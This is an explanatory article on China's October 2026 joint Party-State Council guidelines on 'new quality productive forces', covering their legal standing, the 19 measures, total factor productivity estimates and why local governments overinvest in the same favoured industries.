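# China's October 2026 guidelines on new quality productive forces: investment bubbles and controllable AI

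## What the document is and what it says

The *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (关于发展新质生产力的意见, hereafter "the Opinions") are a Chinese policy document that the Central Committee of the Communist Party and the State Council jointly issued and made public on 9 October 2026. English-language news outlets usually call the text "guidelines". The Central Committee is the Party's leading body between its congresses, and the State Council is China's cabinet. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader and China's president, introduced the term "new quality productive forces" in 2023 for innovation-driven production that combines high technology, high efficiency and high quality. In 19 numbered measures, the two bodies tell ministries and local governments how to promote this kind of production, covering subjects from basic research and robots to tax breaks, green power and scientists' pay.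 They also warn local officials against investment bubbles, threaten to hold them responsible for major losses, and call for systems to keep artificial intelligence "safe, reliable and controllable".

Xinhua, the state news agency, released the full text, *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), at 18:02 that Friday. Later that night it published an interview about the text with an unnamed official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's economic planning agency.

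### High political rank, little legal force

Chinese legislation has a fixed order of rank, which Jamie Horsley describes in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*. Laws, which the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee adopts, rank highest. Below them are administrative regulations, which the State Council adopts, and then rules, which ministries and local governments adopt. There are also, by a conservative estimate, millions of official directives that are not legislation. People call them "red-headed documents" after their letterhead.

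Joint opinions of the Central Committee and the State Council have no settled place in this order, and legal scholars have argued over whether they are Party rules, state rules or both. Fan Ying (樊英, 2024), in *论党政机关联合制定文件的司法适用*, a study of how Chinese courts use joint Party-government documents, concludes that such documents fit none of the existing categories of legal source. They are still routinely used to govern. Fan counted 825 issued by the central Party and government bodies, or their general offices, between 1949 and the end of 2022. Some deal with internal matters such as staffing. The rest, including the Opinions, set the direction for a whole field of policy and leave the details to the government.

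In a text like this, the leadership announces what it wants. Ministries and local governments then write detailed rules to carry it out, and those rules create duties for firms and citizens. Fan searched two case databases and found 1,322 judgments up to the end of 2022 that mentioned a joint document. Judges used the documents to establish facts or support their reasoning, but never as the direct basis of a ruling. In criminal trials, the policy-setting documents had no real effect because only the criminal law can define an offence.

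No agency can fine a company for breaching the Opinions as such. Under Article 16 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), only legislation can create an administrative penalty, a category that includes fines, confiscation, the loss of a licence and orders to close a business. A ministry cannot get round this with an ordinary notice, because the State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (2018) forbade agencies to create licences, penalties or compulsory measures in that way. A ministry could write a formal rule that includes a penalty, but where no law or administrative regulation covers the matter, the 2021 law limits such a rule to penalties such as a warning, a circulated notice of criticism or a capped fine.

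A joint document can still harm businesses. In 2021 the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued one on cutting homework and after-school tutoring, and tutoring schools around the country could no longer perform their contracts. Fan cites a district court in Shaanxi province that treated this as a classic change of circumstances. The policy shift ended the schools' business there without any fine. Companies also have almost no way to contest a joint document. In 135 of the judgments, someone had asked for a legality review of one, and no court carried out the review. In a case from Baoshan, in Yunnan province, the court found no government rule on the matter and accepted a local joint document from 1990 as grounds for an official decision.

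Unlike companies, officials answer to both issuers, through the government hierarchy and through the Party. In Xinhua's version of the interview, *国家发展改革委有关负责人就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026), the NDRC official called carrying out the Opinions a "major political task". How long that pressure will last is uncertain. China IPR's *New CPC and State Council Opinions on Improving IP Protection* (2019), a specialist's comment on an earlier joint text about patents and copyright, describes such documents as easy to dismiss because they have typically brought only "an ephemeral higher state of vigilance". But the joint issue is itself a sign of support from the top, and some of the promises in these documents may turn into lasting changes.

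The Opinions have weaker legal footing than a five-year plan, China's best-known kind of policy document. On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress passed a National Development Planning Law, which gives legal backing to the country's main policy blueprints, according to Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026). Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reports that the Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the legislature reviews and approves it. Each plan has to include goals and indicators, and the government has to evaluate progress at the midpoint and at the end. Under the definition in UNEP's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Development Planning*, the law applies only to the Five-Year Plan itself, so the Opinions fall outside it. The Opinions contain no deadlines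 and no numerical targets for growth, investment or productivity, so it will be hard to show later that they failed.

### The 19 measures

The text has seven parts. The middle five contain the measures, and each of these parts covers one of the "areas of innovation" that the leadership wants to advance.

| Part | Measures | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| General requirements | none | Guiding principles; a large rise in total factor productivity (output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain) as the core mark of success |
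| Science and technology | 1–5 | Basic research, key technologies, national laboratories, research by companies, commercial use of results |
| Joining science with industry | 6–10 | Traditional, emerging and future industries, the digital economy, AI |
| Ways of developing | 11–13 | Low-carbon economy, environmental policy tools, energy |
| Institutions | 14–17 | Science reform, market regulation, finance, foreign cooperation |
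| Talent | 18–19 | Training, pay, assessment and movement between jobs |
| Implementation | none | Warnings to officials, accountability, bodies in charge |

Most of this is support for companies. Under measure 4, the government is to raise the extra tax deduction for companies' research spending, set up a system of corporate research reserves, and back capable private firms to lead major national research projects. In an interview with the state-run Global Times, the Beijing economist Tian Yun singled out this stronger backing as an important institutional change (Tao and Ma, 2026, *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*). Measure 5 would have universities license their inventions to small firms, which could use them first and pay later. Measure 16 covers finance for young technology companies, including venture capital, bank loans, bonds and insurance.

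The industrial list is very wide. Measure 6 covers mining, metals, chemicals, textiles, shipbuilding and construction, as well as seeds, farm machinery and grain. Measure 8 covers quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and sixth-generation mobile networks, which barely have a market yet. A local government with no laboratory or robot factory could still find something on the list to work on, and the NDRC's explanations suggest that the drafters intended this.

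The document includes some restraints along with its promises. Measure 1 includes an instruction not to duplicate large research facilities. In measure 7, on emerging industries, the leadership tells regions to divide up the work and avoid "involution-style" competition, in which firms or localities spend more and more for no overall gain. The same measure supports the low-altitude economy (businesses built on civilian drones, air taxis and small aircraft) only if it is safe.

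The closing part puts the NDRC and the Office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission in charge. The Office is the staff of the Party commission that steers economic policy. The two bodies are to coordinate theoretical research, strategic planning, work across regions and ministries, and the monitoring and evaluation of results. One is a government agency and the other a Party office, in line with the document's joint issue by the Party and the government. Both are economic bodies, and no AI or technology regulator is named.

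### Where the headline passages stand

The AI safety requirement is the last of four sentences in measure 10, which covers "AI Plus", the national programme to spread AI through industry, services and government. The first three sentences call for more AI in old industries, cars, phones and humanoid robots, supported by more computing power, more data and pilot bases for testing. The fourth, 28 Chinese characters long, calls for technology monitoring, risk-warning and emergency-response systems to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. Measure 15, on market regulation, adds 13 characters on strengthening governance in AI, biology and similar fields. The Opinions contain nothing else specifically on the risks of AI.

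The warnings about bubbles follow the 19 measures, in the section on implementation. The leadership tells officials not to neglect the real economy for speculation, pursue size and completeness, create bubbles, or let existing industry hollow out while they chase novelty. It also forbids them to misuse policies in the name of new quality productive forces. Anyone who causes major losses by joining a rush into the same projects or by "blind investment" (funding a project without showing that the area has the conditions for it) is to face serious consequences.

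Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reverses the order. It opens by reporting that China "will tighten oversight of its drive into advanced technology", and mentions the AI Plus programme and the push for "disruptive" innovation further down. The warnings it reports are all in the Chinese text, but a reader who stopped at the headline would take the Opinions for a regulatory crackdown, when most of the document is a plan to expand the same industries.

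Chinese state media led their coverage with the plan. CGTN's *China rolls out 19 measures to advance new quality productive forces* (2026) and Tao and Ma's Global Times article both give the number of measures in their headlines. The Global Times article doesn't mention the bubble warnings until its second-to-last paragraph and leaves out AI safety. China Daily's *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026), which is Xinhua's English dispatch, mentions neither subject, and neither does China Daily's own report, published later that evening under the same title. The closest either comes is a phrase about "coordinating development and security".

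Beijing publicized the warnings about bubbles and accountability at home. Xinhua's *中共中央、国务院印发《关于发展新质生产力的意见》* (2026), the official summary in Chinese, went out eight minutes after the full text and repeats those passages almost word for word. Xinhua's English dispatch is milder. The Chinese summary leaves out the sentence on AI safety, giving only the title of measure 10, and Xinhua's shortened version of the NDRC interview omits the question about AI. Beijing News' *国家发展改革委有关负责同志就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026), a fuller version published the next morning, includes that exchange. Asked why the leadership had put such stress on AI Plus, the official cited strategic competition, industrial upgrading, and the long work of getting AI into wide use. Safety was the last of four items under that final point.

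Reuters therefore had better grounds for the first half of its headline than for the second. The bubble warning is short, but it contains the text's only explicit threat, and the government gave the warning considerable weight when explaining why it issued the Opinions.

### Why the leadership issued it now

The interviewer asked the NDRC official why the guidelines came out three years after Xi first used the term "new quality productive forces", and the official gave three reasons.

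The first aim of the Opinions was to put Xi's statements into practice. He had spoken about new quality productive forces at meetings and on provincial tours since July 2023, and the document was meant to turn those remarks into a guide to action and a common standard for the whole country. This reads partly as protocol, but it also has some practical content, because local governments had until then worked from speeches that left them a lot of room for interpretation.

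The second reason was the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The official wanted the country to start the period with a shared understanding. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that in October 2025 the Party wanted the plan to make high-quality development its main theme, raise total factor productivity steadily and develop new quality productive forces "in accordance with local conditions". The legislature approved the outline of the plan on 12 March 2026. The outline is far longer than the Opinions, which take up one of its themes. The English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has 62 chapters on subjects ranging from industry to Hong Kong and relations with Taiwan.

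The third and most informative reason is that the leadership wanted to correct problems that had begun to appear in practice. In the Beijing News version, the official listed three such problems.

- Some people took new quality productive forces to mean emerging and future industries only, and neglected the upgrading of traditional ones. (Emerging industries, in official usage, are already growing, as robots and new-energy vehicles are; future industries, such as quantum technology, are still forming.)
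- Some pushed development and forgot reform.
- Some regions had planned the same emerging and future industries as everyone else, with no regard for local conditions.

The shortened Xinhua interview lacks the item about reform at this point, though a later answer in it touches on the same complaint.

The official then tied these problems to the four principles in the opening part of the Opinions: let innovation lead, treat reform as the key, suit measures to local conditions, and build the new before breaking up the old. The official described all four as corrections to blind planning and investment and to rushes into fashionable industries, meant to keep the whole effort from turning into a bubble. Asked about the proper role of government, the official said it must not, among other things, compete ruthlessly for investors, start new projects to follow trends, or burn money.

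Beijing had targeted similar habits in its March planning law. China Policy's analysis of the law, *Two Sessions* (2026), describes it as an attempt to reduce the discretion of local governments and ministries, and to curb vanity projects and the heavy borrowing that turns into hidden local debt. In the interview, the NDRC official did not name a province or a failed project, or estimate how much money local governments had already lost.

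## "New quality productive forces" and how they are measured

Officials who equated new quality productive forces with emerging and future industries had some reason to, because Xi introduced the term while discussing those industries. On 8 September 2023, after a briefing from the leaders of Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province, he told them to pool their scientific resources, lead the development of emerging and future industries, and speed up the formation of "new quality productive forces" (quoted in Han Wenlong, *新质生产力的政治经济学阐释*, 2024). He used the phrase again that December at the leadership's annual economic meeting, according to Xinhua's *Xictionary* (2024), a glossary of his terms. In early February 2024, Trivium China's *Xi's big idea* still described it as a buzzword with "little explanation of what it actually means".

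Xi had given a definition two days earlier, on 31 January 2024, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders. CSIS, a Washington think tank, translated the official account as *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces*. He described an advanced kind of production that is led by innovation and breaks with the traditional path of growth. It comes from technological breakthroughs, the deep upgrading of industry, and new ways of allocating labour, capital and other inputs. Its basic content is a leap in workers, in the means and objects of labour, and in how producers combine them. Its "core sign" is a large rise in total factor productivity. The leadership reused nearly all of this wording in the opening paragraph of the Opinions.

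English versions of the term differ because the Chinese character 质 can mean the nature of a thing or how good it is. CSIS uses "new qualitative productive forces", while gov.cn, the State Council's website, uses "new productive forces".

### The Marxist vocabulary

"Productive forces" is Karl Marx's term for the people and their skills, equipment, materials and technical knowledge that a society uses in production. "Relations of production" are the arrangements under which people produce, such as who owns the equipment, who directs the work and who gets what share of the proceeds. In the Beijing News version of the interview, the NDRC official repeated the standard doctrine that the forces determine the relations, the relations act back on the forces, and the conflict between them drives social development.

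Chinese policy documents use the doctrine to justify institutional reform. For example, if a university owns a professor's invention and has no reason to license it, a relation of production is holding back a productive force. Measure 14 of the Opinions would extend a reform that gives researchers rights in the inventions they make at work. Measure 9 calls for rules on who owns data, who may trade it and who shares the income. Few Western readers would recognise either measure as Marxism, but both are what the leadership means when it asks for relations of production "better suited" to the new forces.

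The division into workers, instruments of labour and objects of labour comes from Marx's account of the work process. In a steel mill, the workers are the furnace crew and the engineers. The instruments (also translated as "means") are the furnaces, sensors and control software. The objects are the materials they work on: iron ore, coal and scrap. A "leap" in all three would be a better-trained crew running a software-controlled furnace on better raw material.

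### Why a steel mill can count

China officially distinguishes new quality productive forces from "high-tech industry" by describing them as a 质态 (the inner quality of production) rather than a 业态 (the outward form it takes, meaning the type of business). The NDRC official said that people must not simply equate them with certain types of business, and that upgrading a traditional industry can develop them too.

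Two days after the Opinions came out, People's Daily's *必须把因地制宜发展新质生产力摆在更加突出的战略位置* (2026) quoted Xi as saying that the policy does not mean neglecting or abandoning traditional industries. Its examples included the steelmakers of Handan, in Hebei province, which are moving from crude smelting to "intelligent" production, and the furniture, appliance and ceramics firms of Foshan in the south. It gave no figures for what any of them had spent or saved, so readers can't tell whether the upgrades paid off.

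In *New forces key to innovation, productivity*, the Peking University economist Yao Yang (2024) interprets new quality productive forces as the capacity to raise total factor productivity, and concludes that every industry can develop them. His example is Shein, a clothing company whose advantage he attributes to flexible production. Under this interpretation, a robot factory that stands half empty would not qualify, however advanced its robots.

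### The four principles

The first of the four principles in the Opinions is innovation, which the NDRC official calls the "logical starting point". It includes new management and institutions as well as new technology. Reform is supposed to let money, people and data move to wherever firms can use them best. Acting by local conditions means that a place should start from the resources, industries and research it already has, since regions differ too much to follow one model. Of the four, this principle is aimed most directly at duplicated local investment.

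Under the last principle, "build the new before breaking up the old", officials are to retire old sources of growth in an orderly way, and only once new ones are firmly established, so that an area does not lose its jobs before it has replacements. In a state television report carried by 华尔街见闻's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动*, Lin Xiaofeng, deputy head of an NDRC innovation centre, summed up the four principles by describing innovation as the driving force, reform as the guarantee, local conditions as the method, and building first as the rhythm.

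Lin described the principles as an interlocking whole, but they can conflict. Reform is meant to move capital and workers out of places where they produce little. Local governments can use the rule about building first to justify keeping a failing plant open until something better arrives. That could take years, and the leadership has not said how long a plant can be kept open for this reason.

### Total factor productivity

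Xi's definition combines this Marxist vocabulary with a measure from mainstream economics, total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the part of output growth that extra workers, buildings and machines do not explain. It can come from a new technology, but also from better management or from closing a bad firm. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy* repeats a favourite example of the economist Arnold Harberger, in which a clothing boss raised his seamstresses' output by 20% by playing background music.

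The calculation, known as growth accounting, is:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are weights that add up to one. Economists usually set them equal to the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. This is exactly right only under perfect competition, as the essay *Is Chinese total factor productivity lower today than it was* points out, so TFP figures depend partly on that assumption.

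In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 5%, capital grows by 6%, and the labour force shrinks by 0.5%. Capital and labour each have a share of one half, so capital contributes 3 points of growth and labour contributes minus 0.25. TFP growth is 5 − 3 + 0.25, or 2.25%. If capital grew by 8% and output still grew by 5%, the extra investment would have added no output. Capital's contribution would rise to 4 points, and TFP growth would fall to 1.25%.

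The same waste can raise GDP for a while, because statisticians count construction as output in the year it happens, whether or not anyone uses the building. Suppose a county has a yearly output of 100 and a capital stock of 300. It spends 3 on a drone factory that never opens, employing builders who were already on the payroll with little to do. GDP that year is 103, up 3%, and productivity seems to have improved too. When the building work stops, output returns to 100, but the capital stock is now 303 (ignoring wear and tear), 1% larger than before. With capital's share at one half, TFP is about half a percent lower than if the county had built nothing. The county can hold its GDP at 103 only by building another useless factory every year, and each one lowers TFP by roughly another half percent.

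This makes TFP a sensible choice, at least in theory, for a leadership worried about bubbles. China also has few other ways to keep growing. The Economist reports that its workforce has shrunk by more than 20 million since 2016. China Daily's commentary on the Opinions, *Top-level policies to boost new quality productive forces* (2026), acknowledges that growth led by property and infrastructure is bringing diminishing returns.

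### What the estimates show

China seldom publishes an official TFP figure, and the Opinions neither name a series to use nor define a "large" rise. Researchers mostly rely on the Penn World Table, an international database maintained by economists at the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis. Its last two main versions give opposite results for China between 2009 and 2019. In version 10, from 2021, TFP shrank, and China ranked 83rd of 118 countries. In version 11, from October 2025, TFP grew by 2.3% a year, the sixth-best result in the world.

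The compilers had switched from GDP estimates by Harry Wu of Peking University, who distrusted the official numbers, to the official numbers themselves. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025) calls this a notable change that brings the table into line with standard databases. TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, so any error in GDP growth causes an equal error in TFP growth. If output in the invented economy had really grown by 3% instead of 5%, its TFP growth would be 0.25% instead of 2.25%.

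Both series are open to doubt. Wu estimated industrial growth from physical quantities, such as tonnes of coal and metres of cloth, which miss a lot of growth as products become more sophisticated. For services such as education, finance and health care, he assumed that output per worker never rises, whereas the official data imply that it grows by 5–6% a year. Robert Inklaar, one of the table's compilers, told The Economist that at least seven economies have managed more than 2%. This suggests that zero is too low for China, but it does little to support 5–6%. Inklaar's other reasons for switching were partly practical. Researchers stop using a database when they can't trace its figures, and other emerging economies also have doubtful statistics.

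Even the more favourable version shows TFP growth slowing. In *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for China*, an index republished by FRED, the US Federal Reserve's data service, TFP rose by about 4.4% a year from 2000 to 2009, 2.3% from 2009 to 2019 and 1.7% from 2019 to 2023, with a small fall in 2022. Covid accounts for some of the latest weakness. The series ends in 2023, the year Xi introduced the term "new quality productive forces", so it can't show whether the policy has worked.

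Output per worker looks better. Xia (2026), in *A shift-share analysis of productivity growth*, a study for the Spanish bank BBVA, used China's economic censuses and found that output per worker grew by 44.5% between 2013 and 2018 and by 43.8% between 2018 and 2023, which is barely a slowdown. But Xia cautions that this measure does not capture overinvestment. In the invented economy, output per worker grows by about 5.5% whether capital grows by 6% or by 8%, and the wasted two points show up only in TFP.

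Xia's breakdown by industry is less favorable to a policy built around factories. Manufacturing's contribution to the growth in output per worker fell from 17.4 percentage points in the first period to 8.5 in the second. Despite China's success in electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels, productivity growth slowed in 21 of 31 branches of manufacturing, including steel, cement, textiles and food processing. Services such as retail, software and business services made up most of the difference, yet the Opinions cover services in only one full sentence, at the end of measure 6, and a few words on green services in measure 11.

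### Is the term too elastic?

The concept covers fusion reactors, grain, ceramics and fast fashion, so it may not help anyone choose between them. Chinese scholars have also used it inconsistently. In a round table on the workforce, *发展新质生产力，需要怎样的新型劳动者？* (2024), the economist Lai Desheng said that new quality productive forces include a set of industries, and listed information technology, high-end manufacturing, biomedicine, modern services, new energy and the digital economy. That is close to the reading the NDRC now rejects. Xi has worried about relabelling too, and in the fuller text of his January 2024 speech, *发展新质生产力是推动高质量发展的内在要求和重要着力点*, he complained of officials who claimed to pursue high-quality development while putting "old wine in new bottles".

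Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, and two colleagues at Peking University tried to make the idea more usable in *新质生产力理论* (Lin, Chen and Fu, 2025). They argue that it is a theory of how advanced production emerges from a place's resources, rather than a set of particular industries or technologies. They warn that a general rush would reduce the theory to a slogan and create a bubble in practice. They propose sorting industries into five types and treating each differently: those where China leads, those where it is catching up, those losing their old advantage, those where a new technology lets it overtake, and those it needs for strategic reasons.

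This is more helpful than a slogan, though a determined official could probably still fit a favourite project into one of the five. The NDRC responds by emphasising local conditions and quality over type of business. TFP should settle such cases, but economists calculate it years later and usually for a whole country, so a mayor deciding between a better furnace and a drone park has no TFP figure to consult. By definition, a project does not qualify merely because its industry is fashionable, but officials need ordinary evidence about costs and customers to choose between projects.

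### Supply, demand and exports

Many economists think China's more urgent problem is that its households buy too little. The International Monetary Fund's regular review of the economy, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), makes a shift to consumption-led growth the main priority. Consumer prices did not rise on average in 2025, and producer prices had been falling for more than three years. The Opinions are almost entirely about supply, and they use the Chinese word for consumption only in passages on green products and energy.

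Weak demand also lowers measured TFP, the leadership's own yardstick. If a very efficient factory can sell only half of what it could make, it produces less but still counts in full as capital.

Chinese officials agreed with the IMF that consumption is important but said that raising it would take time, because culture, demography and the stage of development keep saving high. They pointed to subsidies for childcare and for trading in old goods. The leadership can also point to other documents that deal with demand. Its October 2025 proposal for the five-year plan, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, calls for a marked rise in the household consumption rate and for expanding domestic demand alongside supply-side reform.

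That is a fair defence of the Opinions as one document among several, but a weaker defence of where the money goes. IMF staff put the cost of China's industrial policy (grants, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors) at about 4% of GDP in 2023. They estimate that doubling social spending in the more rural regions would cost 1% of GDP a year and raise consumption by 1.8% of GDP. The government could presumably do more for households without giving up its technology programme.

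The dispute extends to trade because goods that Chinese households don't buy tend to be exported. IMF staff argue that subsidies have increased industrial production while demand at home stayed weak, which pushed down export prices and made China more dependent on foreign buyers. China's current account surplus, a broad measure of the trade balance, rose from 1.4% of GDP in 2023 to an estimated 3.3% in 2025. The European Union and Canada have put tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles. A plan to expand production of robots, batteries and ships could add to trade tensions.

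Chinese officials dispute much of this. They told the IMF that industrial policy corrects market failures and spreads useful technology to other countries, and that their subsidies comply with World Trade Organization rules. They also said the 4% estimate is too high because it extrapolates from listed companies, which receive more support than others. IMF staff accept that this may inflate the estimate, but add that it omits some kinds of support, including equity from government investment funds, and that counting these would raise it. The officials said they would regulate local subsidies that conflict with national priorities, and that their campaign against involution-style competition was already raising prices and capacity utilization in the industries it targets. They also expect AI to raise productivity.

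IMF staff estimate that industrial policy may be lowering the level of China's GDP by about 2% by steering capital and labour to the wrong firms. An economy that produces 2% less with the same workers and machines has, by definition, 2% lower total factor productivity (TFP). The leadership has chosen TFP as the measure of new quality productive forces, so if the estimate is roughly right, some of the tools it uses to promote them are lowering that measure. Officials promised the IMF "some adjustments" to industrial policy, but also said they would keep using it to support new priority sectors.

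## Why local governments rush into the same industries

Local governments provide much of the cheap land, tax relief and equity behind China's industrial policy. The Opinions end with warnings from the leadership to the officials who run these governments. Chinese media call the passage the "three must-nots and one strict ban" (三个不能、一个严禁), and People's Daily ran a separate article about it on 12 October 2026. The first must-not covers speculation and bubbles, the second covers hollowing-out and gaps between old and new industries, and the third covers the blind pursuit of novelty, while the ban covers the misuse of policies.

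### The dangers in the text

The Opinions do not define any of these terms. The table gives their usual meanings, with examples from an invented county that has old textile mills and wants to make drones.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented county |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble (泡沫化) | Investment runs far ahead of the demand that could pay for it | It builds a plant for 100,000 drones a year and has orders for 5,000 |
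| Drift into speculation (脱实向虚) | Money leaves production for financial dealing | Its drone fund trades stakes in start-ups, and nobody builds anything |
| Hollowing-out (产业空心化) | Manufacturing shrinks until the area loses its industrial base | The mills and their suppliers leave for good |
| Gap between industries (产业断层) | Old industry closes before the new one can replace it | The mills close three years before the drone plant opens |
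| Blind investment (盲目投资) | Officials fund a project without showing that the place has the conditions for it | It has no engineers, parts suppliers or airspace for testing |
| Swarming (一哄而上) | Many places enter the same industry at once | Thirty other counties build drone plants too |

*高手解读政策，重点看这4个地方* (人神共奋, 2026) calls the "drift into speculation" the most serious charge in the passage. The writer, a private fund manager who uses a pen name, recalls that the phrase once referred to property and the companies through which local governments borrow. The writer thinks it is meant here to stop people from passing money around the financial system, or talking up valuations, under a fashionable label.

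In *培育壮大新兴产业和未来产业* (2026), Xiangli Bin, a deputy head of the NDRC, wrote that manufacturing's share of an economy normally peaks and then declines as a country grows richer, but that industry hollows out if the share falls too low. Xiangli's remedy was to build up new industries and upgrade old ones. Officials who fear hollowing-out will want more factories, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about bubbles.

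Blind investment and swarming often occur together, but either can happen alone. Tide News' *国家发改委三天连发四文 什么信号？* (2026) repeats two cases that the magazine Banyuetan exposed in June 2026. A province in central China planned three AI computing centres totalling 1,200 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). It had fewer than a hundred digital companies, which together needed less than 200 petaflops. That looks like blind investment, though a centre can also sell computing power to customers elsewhere, and measure 9 of the Opinions supports a national network for doing so. In an eastern province, several cities each planned a centre with at least ten thousand AI chips for largely the same work. This was swarming, even though each city might have had a sound case for its own centre.

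An asset-price bubble, by contrast, can form without anyone building a factory. Guan Jingjing describes one in *新质生产力不应成为资本炒作噱头* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). Gold Mantis, a building-decoration company, had worked on the fittings of a rocket launch site and a data-centre office block. In April 2026, after rumours of a huge airport contract in Vietnam, investors named it the "first space-decoration stock", and its shares rose by the exchange's daily limit on eleven days. The company had to announce repeatedly that it built no rockets and ran no data centres. A month later, investors seized on Mona Lisa, a maker of ceramic tiles, because some AI chips sit on ceramic bases. Shareholders lose money when such a bubble bursts, whereas the failure of a county's drone plant hurts its taxpayers and lenders, even if no share price ever rose.

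Overcapacity means that an industry can produce much more than it can sell at prices that cover its costs. It can result from swarming, or from a collapse in demand after sensible investment. In involution-style competition, which sometimes starts before there is overcapacity, firms cut prices below cost to keep market share, and cities offer ever larger subsidies to win the same factory. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the word "involution" well known in the 1960s with a study of Javanese rice farming, in which more and more labour went into the fields without raising output per head. The Chinese word, 内卷, became popular slang around 2020 for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off.

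### How the incentives work

The rush usually starts when the leadership names industries in a plan. Officials learn what their superiors want to see, but seldom how much is enough. 人神共奋 argues that without a limit anyone can check, a local government's best strategy is to do more than is needed. Local officials take the credit if a project succeeds and can explain it away if it fails. The Opinions may encourage this behaviour even as the leadership condemns it, since measures 7 and 8 name more than a dozen favoured industries.

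Businesses also respond to the list. Tide News found that established firms in Zhejiang province had become reluctant to call themselves traditional and kept trying to pass as emerging ones. A textile entrepreneur there complained that officials hardly mentioned textiles any more on their visits or in important speeches.

The prospect of promotion gives local officials a personal reason to back the industries Beijing favors. Li Hongbin and Zhou Li-An (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that those with faster-growing economies were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. However, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no reward for growth in the Party's top ranks, where connections, education and the revenue a province collected mattered more. Landry,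 Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, compared several levels of government and found a stronger link between growth and promotion at lower levels. The incentive is therefore probably strongest in cities and counties, which recruit most of the factories. All of this evidence is fairly old, however, and in 2013 the Party told its personnel offices to stop judging officials mainly by GDP, so officials may now rely partly on showpiece projects such as robot plants, rather than growth figures, to earn promotion.

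Local governments also have a financial reason to attract factories. They keep half of value-added tax and 40% of corporate income tax, and their share of value-added tax goes largely to the place where a company produces. A city with a car plant therefore collects tax on cars sold all over the country. Cities have long sold industrial land cheaply to attract such plants and made up the difference by selling land for housing at high prices. But land-sale revenue fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, which gave cities more reason to look for new taxpayers.

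Companies can use one city's offer to get a better one from another. A city that wants a battery maker may offer a finished building, several years of tax refunds and an equity investment from its investment fund. If a neighbour offers more, the city has to match it or lose the plant. The second offer often creates no new production and only changes which city gets the plant. In the Beijing News interview, the NDRC official ruled out this kind of ruthless competition for investors.

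When a project fails, others often bear the losses. State banks supply much of the credit, and the project may belong to a city-owned company whose debts do not appear in the city's budget. If enough cities get into trouble, the central government may step in, as it did in November 2024 with a programme to refinance 10 trillion yuan of hidden local debt. City leaders also often move on within a few years, before a large plant has had time to fail, and leave any failure to their successors.

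### Why too many places enter

A small invented example shows how sensible decisions can add up to a large national loss. A new industry can support ten profitable local clusters, each worth 4 billion yuan to its area. Entering costs 1 billion, which nobody gets back. Officials cannot tell in advance which places will succeed, so every entrant has the same chance:

expected gain per entrant = (10 ÷ number of entrants) × 4 billion − 1 billion

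| Entrants | Expected gain for each | Gain for the country |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 billion | 30 billion |
| 20 | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.6 billion | −60 billion |

With a hundred entrants, each place can expect to get back 0.4 billion for the 1 billion it spends. An official who bore the whole cost would stay out. But suppose the official gets full credit for a success and bears only 30% of the cost, because banks, Beijing and a successor will absorb the rest. The expected benefit is still 0.4 billion, but the official's share of the cost is 0.3 billion, so entering looks worthwhile. The same is true for any share below 40%.

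Making officials bear more of the cost would therefore help, but it would not solve the whole problem. Even if they bore all of it, they would keep entering until there were 40 entrants. In this example, each entrant after the tenth adds nothing to the industry, costs the country 1 billion and reduces the others' chances of success. Somebody has to limit the number of entrants or find out which places are likely to succeed.

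Local governments must show thoroughly that they have the basic conditions for an industry before they plan for it, Ren Zhongbao, a deputy head of the high-technology department at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said at a press conference on 20 October 2026, according to Yicai's *不能一哄而上，国家发改委再发声* (2026). Places without the engineers and suppliers an industry needs are less likely to succeed, and most of them should stay out. Ren also said the NDRC would make provincial planning offices control the plans of the cities and counties below them. For hydrogen, where investment in some parts of the industry had become rather heated, the NDRC was preparing a scheme to decide where major projects should go.

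A provincial government can stop its own cities from building the same plant, but its leaders also want growth and tax revenue, and they have little reason to give up an industry so that another province can have it. Only the central government can decide which provinces get which industries, and it does not always choose well.

### What research and past booms show

Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to sort three million central, provincial and city government documents from 2000 to 2022. They extracted the industries each policy favoured and the tools it used. They then traced how policies passed down from Beijing and spread between regions, and matched the policies with data on firms. They document several harms, including production in the wrong places and overcapacity across whole industries. In a cruder count, Yicai's research institute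 found that 257 of 291 cities listed drones, air taxis and general aviation in their new five-year plans.

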